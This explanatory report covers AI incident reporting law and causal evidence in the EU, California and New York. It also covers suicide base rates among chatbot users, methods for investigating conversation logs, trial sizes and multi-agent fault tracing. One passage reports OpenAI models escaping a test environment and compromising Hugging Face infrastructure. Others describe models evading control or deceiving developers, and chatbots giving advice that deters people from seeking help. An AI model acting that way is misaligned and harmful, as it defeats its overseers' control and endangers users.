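A separate field for causal confidence would let a database keep its low threshold and still record doubt about the cause. Like a scale for single cases, it would need a stated baseline and a grade for each link, such as not assessed, alleged, supported or contradicted. With only the sister's account, the man's entry would list the behavioural link as alleged and the outcome link as not assessed. If the ten o'clock text emerged, an editor could mark the behavioural link as contradicted when the baseline is "no AI", but leave it as alleged when the baseline is a correct answer. If hospital records showed that the infection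 was still treatable at eleven, the outcome link would change to supported. Researchers could then count only the entries in which both links had support, and engineers could still read every entry.

CSET's "yes", "no" and "maybe" were a step in this direction, but each mark covered both links. Grading the links separately would take more work, and editors would often disagree, as doctors do even when they have complete hospital records. Two editors could grade each disputed case independently and publish both grades. Most entries would probably stay at "not assessed", but using that grade would let an editor publish the warning on the day the newspaper story appeared.

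## How sure must a company be before it has to report an incident?

An editor can publish the death of the man with the fever as an allegation and correct the entry later. The company behind the chatbot has a harder decision, because some laws require it to report serious incidents to a regulator within days. If the company learns of his death from the newspaper, it has the conversation but not the hospital records or the text message from ten o'clock. It can't yet know whether he would have gone to hospital after a better answer, or whether treatment would have saved him.

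### Why suspicion can be enough

Civil courts set the standard of proof at a probability of one half because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. A wrong decision on a £500,000 claim either takes that sum from a company that did no harm or denies it to a family that was owed it.

An unnecessary report costs much less than a failure to report a real fault. Suppose a report costs £5,000 in staff time, and failing to report a real fault leads to another £100,000 of harm before anyone notices it. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the advice caused the harm is above 5 per cent. A report is also not a final decision, since the regulator can look into it and close the file.

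Reports are most useful when a regulator can look at many of them together. With "no AI" as the baseline, a company that reported only the deaths its advice had probably caused would report none of the 200 deaths among people like the man, although the advice had caused at least 60 of them. If the company reported them all, the regulator would see that 200 people had died after receiving much the same answer.

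### Article 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or another listed harm. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

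| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most kinds, including serious harm to health | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the serious incident. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company could argue that the period hasn't started while the cause is in doubt. That would defeat the purpose of a duty based on suspicion. A regulator would more sensibly start counting when the company knows of the death and has some reason to connect it with its system.

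The first report can be incomplete. The company could describe the conversation, identify the model version and explain that it doesn't yet know what the man would have done without the advice or when his infection became untreatable. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The company must tell the authorities what it plans to do before it alters the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. If it quietly corrected the chatbot's answers about fever, nobody might be able to test what the old version told people. An urgent correction need not wait, since the company can notify the authorities and change the system on the same day, but the company should keep a copy of the old version.

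### The Commission's draft guidance

In September 2025 the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* set out a but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This wording seems to cover deaths that the malfunction only hastened.

The test removes only the malfunction and keeps the rest of the system in place. If the malfunction was a wrong answer, the natural baseline is a correct answer. If everyone had followed a correct answer, at least 60 per cent of the 200 deaths would not have happened, so the choice of baseline alone could determine whether a cautious company reports the incident.

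The draft also gives examples of indirect harm. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. In another, a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. A human decision between the output and the harm doesn't remove the duty to report. If the duty applies when that decision is made by a doctor, who has the training to question the system, it should also apply when it is made by a feverish man with no medical training.

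The draft is less clear about how strong the link must be. It adds, in brackets after the but-for test, that the harm need only have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to occur. These are different standards, because a 40 per cent chance is a reasonable likelihood but not more probable than not.

The looser standard fits the law better. Article 73 is binding and the guidance is not, and if a company had to think the link more probable than not, the Act's separate reference to suspicion would add nothing for deaths. "More probable" can be read as defining a causal link, and "reasonable likelihood" as describing how sure the company must be that there was one. If the man was already confused when he asked, the company can't show that waiting probably killed him, but there is a real possibility that it did, so the company would report.

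The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, but it does cover incidents due to foreseeable misuse. A company could not rely on the exclusion just because its terms of service forbid medical questions, since it knows that people ask them. The exclusion would make more sense in a lawsuit about who should pay. The first purpose the Commission gives for the reporting duty is early warning, and a regulator would particularly want to hear about an unexpected use that kills someone.

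The guidance still appears to be a draft. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a consultation that closed in November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, the Commission's page still had only the draft.

### Which chatbots the high-risk rules leave out

The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force in July 2026. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for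 AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers, start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one of the missing standards as published.

Article 73's reporting duty formally took effect in August 2026, because the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not postpone it by name. However, they postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the duty seems to cover no systems until those rules apply. Even then, a system already on the market will generally come under the Act only if its design changes significantly.

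Most chatbots that give advice will fall outside Annex III, including a chatbot that advises people about debt, one that tells a tenant the deadline for a claim, or a general chatbot that answers a question about a fever. The annex covers software that scores people's credit, helps judges apply the law, ranks emergency calls or sorts emergency patients.

A chatbot sold for diagnosis may count as a medical device, and so may many tools for sorting patients. High-risk medical devices have their own reporting system for injuries and deaths, so Article 73 requires reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance's medical examples are therefore rather odd. The first involves software that reads scans for doctors, which is ordinarily a medical device, so the injury would usually be reportable under the medical device system.

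### General-purpose models

The man's death is more likely to be reportable under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later.

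Article 55 has no causal test, and the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission's draft therefore refers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Under its ninth commitment, a company reports a death if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the death directly or indirectly. The company has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health. Both periods start when it learns that the model was involved, which avoids the circular deadline in Article 73.

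By that wording, a single death after bad advice is enough. A signatory that had read both the newspaper story and the conversation would have good reason to suspect a link and should report it. The Code expressly lists the death of "a person", so a signatory would have a weak argument if it objected that a duty about systemic risk can't extend to one man with sepsis. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* does note that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

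According to act legal, the Commission's template for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies need that reassurance because a bereaved family might later obtain the report through a court, for instance under the disclosure rules in the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

The best-known incidents under Article 55 so far concern security. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about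 it and was in contact with the company. Regulators are less likely to hear about a private conversation with an AI from anyone other than the company that provides it.

### California and New York

In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

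One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The other kinds are death or injury caused by tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

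Under SB 53, one death can be enough to require a report if a developer has lost control of its model, but a chatbot that tells a man to wait until morning is not out of control in that sense. The law would not require a report even if the same bad answer caused 60 deaths in separate conversations. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, which is similar to arguing that the user could have found the same advice through a web search.

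New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the deadline ran from when a company had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, which is close to the European idea of suspicion. But the bill applied to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, that a model had "caused or materially enabled". Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's.

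| Rule | How sure the company must be | Is the man's death reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Link established or suspected | No, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| Article 55 and the Code | Link established, or suspected with reasonable likelihood | Probably, within 10 days |
| SB 53 | Has discovered a listed incident | No |
| RAISE Act | Has learned of a listed incident; the 2025 bill also covered reasonable belief | No |

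The two American laws exclude his death because of the type and scale of the harm, so they would not require a report even if his family proved causation beyond doubt.

### What medicine requires

Article 73 closely follows the EU's rules for medical devices, which set the same reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. For most serious incidents, a device manufacturer must report once a causal link is "reasonably possible", which seems easier to meet than Article 73's "reasonable likelihood". For a death, the manufacturer must report as soon as it suspects a link. The device rules also require a manufacturer to report an incident if it is unsure whether the incident is reportable. Article 73 has no such requirement, and adding one would resolve most of the doubts about the draft guidance.

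American rules go further in some respects. A device manufacturer must report when information "reasonably suggests" that its product may have caused or contributed to a death, and the definition expressly includes user error. The European definition of a device incident, which the Commission's draft quotes in a footnote, likewise includes user mistakes caused by a product's ergonomic features. Both definitions suit chatbots better than a rule that excludes users' unexpected errors, because a confusing answer can cause the error.

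American drug companies must report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible. Under the same regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, so a company can report early without conceding a lawsuit.

### Missed signals and false alarms

A drug company hears about patients who took its drug, often from doctors who already suspect the drug caused harm. If a chatbot company had to report every death that followed a health question, it would report many deaths that its advice didn't cause. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about symptoms in one month. Within that month, 5,000 of them die for reasons unrelated to the advice, and another 50 die because of bad advice. The table compares three reporting rules, with invented but plausible results.

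| The company reports a death if | Deaths caused by advice | Coincidental deaths | Share caused by advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person had asked about symptoms | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| The advice could have contributed in a specific way | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| The advice probably caused it | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The strictest rule produces the most accurate reports but misses 40 of the 50 deaths. Moving to the middle rule adds 185 reports, of which 30 concern real harm. That is 16 per cent, well above the 5 per cent at which reporting was worthwhile. The broadest rule adds another 4,850 reports, of which only ten, or about 0.2 per cent, identify further deaths, and the regulator might overlook the important reports among them.

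The middle rule is a reasonable reading of "suspects". The company should be able to point to something in the advice, such as telling someone with signs of sepsis to wait, and to a harm that this could have led to. A death that follows a conversation is not enough by itself. The company should not need the hospital records or a firm view about what the person would otherwise have done.

Regulators also learn less from each additional report of a similar incident, since the first death after a particular answer may reveal the fault and later ones mostly confirm it. For this reason, the EU's medical device rules let manufacturers send periodic summaries of similar incidents once they know the cause, if regulators agree. AI companies could do the same if they still reported the first few cases individually.

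Even a low threshold doesn't help if the company never learns that the user died. The chatbot's maker knows only that a man with a fever stopped typing just after eleven, as thousands of healthy users do every night. The Code of Practice suggests that companies look for incidents in news coverage, police reports and incident databases, and make it easier for users and others to report them.

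## What can a safety team learn from conversation logs and experiments?

A company's safety team will sometimes learn that a user died soon after talking to its chatbot. When a chatbot has a huge number of users, some deaths will follow conversations by coincidence, so the team needs to know how many such deaths to expect before it draws conclusions from one. The best figures are for suicide, which is also the subject of many of the lawsuits.

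### How many deaths would happen anyway?

ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The world suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year with global estimates (UN News, 2025). At that rate, about 89,000 users would die by suicide in a year, or 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it within days of their death, simply because they used it every week.

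The expected number depends on where the users live. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* gives age-adjusted 2021 rates of 5.2 per 100,000 in Yemen, 14.1 in the United States and 25.5 in Zimbabwe. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that about 18 per cent of ChatGPT's users are American. Applying the unadjusted American rate for 2024, 14.4, to those users and the world rate to everyone else raises the total to about 99,000. That figure will need updating, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base.

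Age makes an even bigger difference. According to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), the American suicide rate in 2024 was 2.3 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14, 9.4 at 15 to 19 and 17.0 at 20 to 24. A company with a million American users in each group should expect 23 suicides a year in the youngest group and 170 in the oldest. Thirty in a year would be worrying in the youngest group but far fewer than expected in the oldest.

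OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds, 1.5 million people have such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter the figure a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to find these conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

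The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users are at greater risk than other people. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 4.6 million American adults, a little under 2 per cent, planned a suicide attempt in 2024. Over a year, OpenAI's weekly 0.15 per cent could add up to anything from 0.15 per cent of users, if they were the same people every week, to nearly 8 per cent, if they were different people every week.

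A death after a conversation about suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Someone who is already planning to die may well mention it to a chatbot they use every day, so the same distress can lead to both the conversation and the death. Most people who have such conversations don't die. Even if all 1,700 people who died had one in their last week, they would be about one in 900 of the users who had one.

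### What the conversation can add

The content of a conversation can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 suicides among its users in a year, on top of 89,000 that would have happened anyway. If the team knows only that someone used the chatbot and died by suicide, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose all 100 of those people had discussed suicide with it, as had a tenth of the others. If the team knows that the person had such a discussion, the chance rises to about 1 per cent. Now suppose 50 people in each group had planned to ask someone for help and dropped the plan right after the chatbot argued against it. For a person whose log shows this, the chance is 50 per cent.

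A real team would not know these numbers, but it could estimate how unusual a conversation is by comparing it with the conversations of similar users who came to no harm. That requires looking beyond the cases that reach the news. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. Searching is also a lot of work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

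Sometimes the log is the only evidence of what a person was thinking. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. According to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how bad she felt, but she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her mother learned about Harry months later.

People could draw opposite conclusions from those facts. Having Harry to talk to may have made it easier for her to hide her distress from people who could have helped, or she might have told nobody without the chatbot. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would look for what she wrote about confiding in other people and how the chatbot replied.

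### Investigating one case

To investigate the death of the man with the fever, the team should first save the conversation and a working copy of the model version he used, which the law may require anyway. It also needs the chatbot's hidden instructions and anything carried over from his earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some risks become clear only over many messages or several conversations. OpenAI therefore gives ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote earlier. It keeps these notes only for a limited time, and if they expire before the team saves them, nobody can fully reproduce the conversation. A mistaken note could also cause a bad answer. In OpenAI's tests, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

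Next, the team can build a timeline of what the man planned before and after the advice. In a case that lasted months, it should record who first raised each idea and whether the person's plans became firmer after the chatbot's replies.

A timeline can also show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after a person's first symptoms of psychosis. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González interviews Karthik Sarma of the University of California, San Francisco, whose patient takes many showers when becoming manic. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom rather than a cause. If the first symptoms came before the heavy use, the chatbot probably didn't start the illness but may have made it worse.

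Sarma and his colleagues plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, partly to find markers that predict a crisis. A company could use such a marker to decide when to restrict access or alert a child's parents, even if the marker doesn't cause the crisis. Frequent showering, for example, might predict mania without causing it.

The team can then rerun the conversation, keeping everything up to and including the man's question the same and generating the reply perhaps 1,000 times. Suppose the reply is to wait in 300 runs of the version he used and in 20 runs of its replacement. The answer he received was not a rare error, and the update has removed most of the problem but not all of it. Even if the replacement gave no wrong answers in 1,000 runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent (with no errors in n runs, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence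 is roughly 3 ÷ n). If a million people a month ask similar questions, that could mean up to about 3,000 wrong answers a month.

A safety team should rerun a long conversation from several starting points. If the chatbot had wrongly concluded an hour earlier that the user had flu, the team might get the same mistake every time it regenerated only the last reply, because the earlier messages are part of the input. Rerunning the conversation from a point before the mistake would show how easily it could have gone differently.

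Companies already compare versions on standard sets of test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. On conversations about the intention to self-harm, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933, roughly halving the gap to a perfect score. On conversations about mental health more broadly, it rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores do not show how often the model makes errors in ordinary use.

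Someone also has to decide which replies are bad. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If half of the replies were bad, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so the clinicians' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Several clinicians should rate a sample of the reruns without knowing which version wrote each reply.

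Reruns can't show how the man would have responded to a better answer. The team could have another model play his part, but that would only predict what someone like him might type. He did receive the wrong answer, so whether it killed him doesn't depend on whether the chatbot gives that answer in 30 per cent of runs or 0.3 per cent. The error rate matters for estimating how many other people are in danger.

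The team should therefore finish by rating the behavioural link and the outcome link separately. The timeline is the main evidence for the behavioural link. If the timeline provides little evidence, experiments on how often people follow AI advice can provide a starting estimate. The outcome rating depends on his medical records, which several doctors should review.

### Trials of chatbot use

A single log can't answer some questions, such as whether one style of chatbot is worse for its users than another. The best-known attempt to answer them began in autumn 2024. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers at OpenAI worked with a team at MIT to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The collaboration also produced the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which found no overall difference between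 kinds of conversation.

All 981 participants in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not compare chatbot use with no AI use. It was also far too small to study deaths. At the US suicide rate, we would expect about 0.01 suicides among 981 people in four weeks.

Later trials were larger but still measured milder outcomes. The British trial found that personal advice led to no lasting improvement in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion mainly measured political opinions.

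A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs. If the risk of harm is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table applies the formula to a year-long trial, using American rates for 2024. The rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts come from the CDC's estimates that 14.3 million adults seriously considered suicide and 2.2 million attempted it.

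| Outcome | Usual yearly risk | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.4% | 400 | 29,000 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.8% | 2,900 | 204,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.0144% | 163,000 | 11.4 million |

Researchers could run a trial large enough to detect a big effect on suicidal thoughts, but the result might not carry over to deaths. According to WHO, there may be more than 20 suicide attempts by others for each adult who dies by suicide. A chatbot could change how often people think about suicide, or how willing they are to report those thoughts, without a proportional change in deaths.

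Ethics limits these trials as much as size does. Researchers can't assign people to a chatbot they expect to harm them, or withhold a safeguard they know to be effective. They can compare two versions when they don't know which is safer, provided participants consent and someone can stop the trial early. Excluding people in crisis makes a trial safer but leaves out people like those whose deaths are in dispute. Recruiting people at ten times the usual risk would cut the number of participants needed to roughly a tenth, but such a trial would need clinicians ready to step in.

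### Releases and model changes as experiments

A company can also learn from changes it already planned to make. If it gives a new version to a random half of its users a few weeks before everyone else, it is in effect running a trial. Even so, it would have trouble detecting an effect on deaths. Among 50 million people, about 370 would die by suicide in a month at the world rate. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20%, and the company would have to find out which users had died.

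Staggered releases can also go region by region. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used a similar rollout to study Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting, and found that Facebook's arrival made mental health slightly worse.

Researchers could use hospital data in a similar study of chatbots. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* covers 3,184 American facilities from 2021 to 2025 and breaks the visits down by age and sex. Suppose a safer version of a chatbot reaches some states in March and the others in June. Between February and May, suspected attempts fall from 60 to 54 per 10,000 emergency visits in the early states, and from 60 to 57 in the others. The late states don't have the new version yet,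 so its estimated effect is the extra fall of 3 per 10,000 in the early states. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The baseline depends on what changed. When a new version replaces an old one, a safety team can compare two sets of answers. An outage or a ban gives a baseline closer to "no AI". For example, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection regulator. Some users will get around a ban or switch to another chatbot, which makes the effect look smaller.

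Comparing suicide rates from year to year is much less informative. PAHO's *Suicide among adolescents and young adults on the rise in the Americas* (2026) reports that the rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by 38 per cent over 21 years, but that period ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AFSP's *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable, Rates Decrease Across Most Racial Groups* (2026) reports that the American rate fell by 2 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while chatbot use was growing quickly. That fall doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Two per cent of American suicides is about 1,000 deaths, so a decline in other causes could easily hide a few hundred deaths caused by chatbots.

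### Harm per exposure

Harm can rise because a chatbot has become more dangerous or only because more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish these cases by dividing estimated harm by estimated exposure, the number of opportunities for that harm to occur. In their study of suicide and self-harm, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users seek support about either, and harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot responds badly.

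They estimated exposure from the number of Americans using chatbots each week and OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent. They estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, which they put at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
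| Harm (bad responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of bad ones grew. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They call a pattern "escalating" when harm per exposure rises while use holds steady or grows. After allowing for uncertainty, they give a 59 per cent probability to "mitigating" and 10 per cent to "escalating". The remaining cases are too unclear to classify.

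The totals are probably much too high. The shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent ordinary traffic. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the 2025 total would be 400,000 instead of 4 million. The trend is more reliable, since it would stay the same if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years. But it also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as ChatGPT.

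Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. Prevented harm is hard to measure, because someone who follows good advice and recovers rarely makes the news. But leaving it out could lead a company to withdraw a chatbot that saves more people than it harms. In an earlier example, a chatbot that wrongly told 100 of 1,000 people to wait still reduced deaths from 200 to 92.

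Of the 100 people told to wait, 20 died. Only 8 would have died after a correct answer, so the mistake caused at least 12 deaths. The 108 lives saved do not cancel that harm, just as a surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still responsible for one careless operation. The net figure compares the chatbot with no AI, which helps a company decide whether to offer it at all. For deciding whether to correct the answer, or whether a family has a claim, it is more useful to compare the wrong answer with a correct one.

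### When several AI agents produce the advice

When several AI agents produce advice together, it is harder to find the fault. Suppose a health app has a summariser that condenses the man's symptoms, a searcher that looks for medical guidance, a writer that drafts the reply and a checker that is meant to block dangerous replies. The summariser leaves out his fast breathing, and the searcher finds a page about flu instead of sepsis. Either mistake alone would have led the writer to tell him to wait.

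Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for tracing responsibility in such cases, which they designed mainly for robots under the direction of AI. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect it intends. The system stores everything in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. An investigator then defines the bad outcome, which here would be a reply telling someone with signs of sepsis to wait, and Audita tests each possible cause in three steps:

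1. **A real path to the outcome.** Audita checks whether the message had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the outcome. If another agent also recommended waiting, but its message arrived after the reply had gone out, Audita excludes it.
2. **Counterfactual dependence.** Audita looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome, sometimes while holding other messages as they actually were. Correcting the summary alone would not have helped, nor would correcting the search, but correcting both would have.
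3. **Replay.** Audita reruns the events with those changes. If the risk of the bad outcome does not fall by a margin set in advance, it does not report the cause.

The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the sum of the number of messages changed and the number deliberately held fixed, so the summariser and the searcher get one half each. Audita also treats a failure to act as a possible cause. If the checker had a duty to block the reply, and blocking it would have been enough to prevent the harm, the checker scores 1. The scores need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of blame. For incidents like these, Du and Chen prove that the first two steps give the same results as the NESS test from tort law.

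A replay is exact only if investigators have the same model weights, fix every source of randomness and process one run at a time. Processing several requests together can slightly change how numbers are rounded. If a commercial model runs on another company's servers, investigators can only repeat the run many times and estimate how far the risk falls.

Du and Chen tested Audita on agents working together on school mathematics problems. They report that it cut errors in assigning responsibility to about a third of those made by a language model that simply reads the log. Simple log-reading is a weak method, since the best log-reading systems on an earlier benchmark named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

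In a case about advice, Audita could help explain where the bad reply came from, but not what the man did after reading it. It also misses anything outside its record, such as a phone call to his sister. The team would still need other evidence to judge whether the reply affected what he did and whether his actions led to the harm.

### When is a fix worth making?

A safety team can justify a fix before anyone knows whether the advice killed the man, using the same comparison that can justify reporting an incident on suspicion. If p is the probability that the fault causes deaths like his, H is the harm from the deaths it would cause if left alone, and C is the burden of the fix, the fix is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ H.

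Suppose the team puts p at 10 per cent. If the fault is real, it will cause four more deaths before the next model replaces this one. Valuing each death at £2 million makes H £8 million. The fix costs £300,000, including staff time and some unnecessary hospital visits. Its expected benefit is 10 per cent of £8 million, or £800,000, so the team should make the fix. It would be worthwhile at any probability above 3.75 per cent, whereas a civil court would ordinarily require more than 50 per cent.

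The probability in this calculation concerns future users, so it can be high even when the advice probably didn't kill this man. Even if he had already decided to sleep it off, the same answer could endanger someone with the same symptoms who hasn't decided what to do.

The cost of a fix must include any harm it does. Suppose the company made its chatbot refuse all questions about fever instead of correcting the answer, and one person was expected to die for lack of good advice. That would add £2 million to the cost and raise the threshold to about 29 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, the refusal would do more harm than good, but the narrower correction would still be worthwhile. If the team couldn't tell whether a change would help or harm people overall, it would have good reason to release the change to a random half of users first and compare how many in each half later sought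 medical care.
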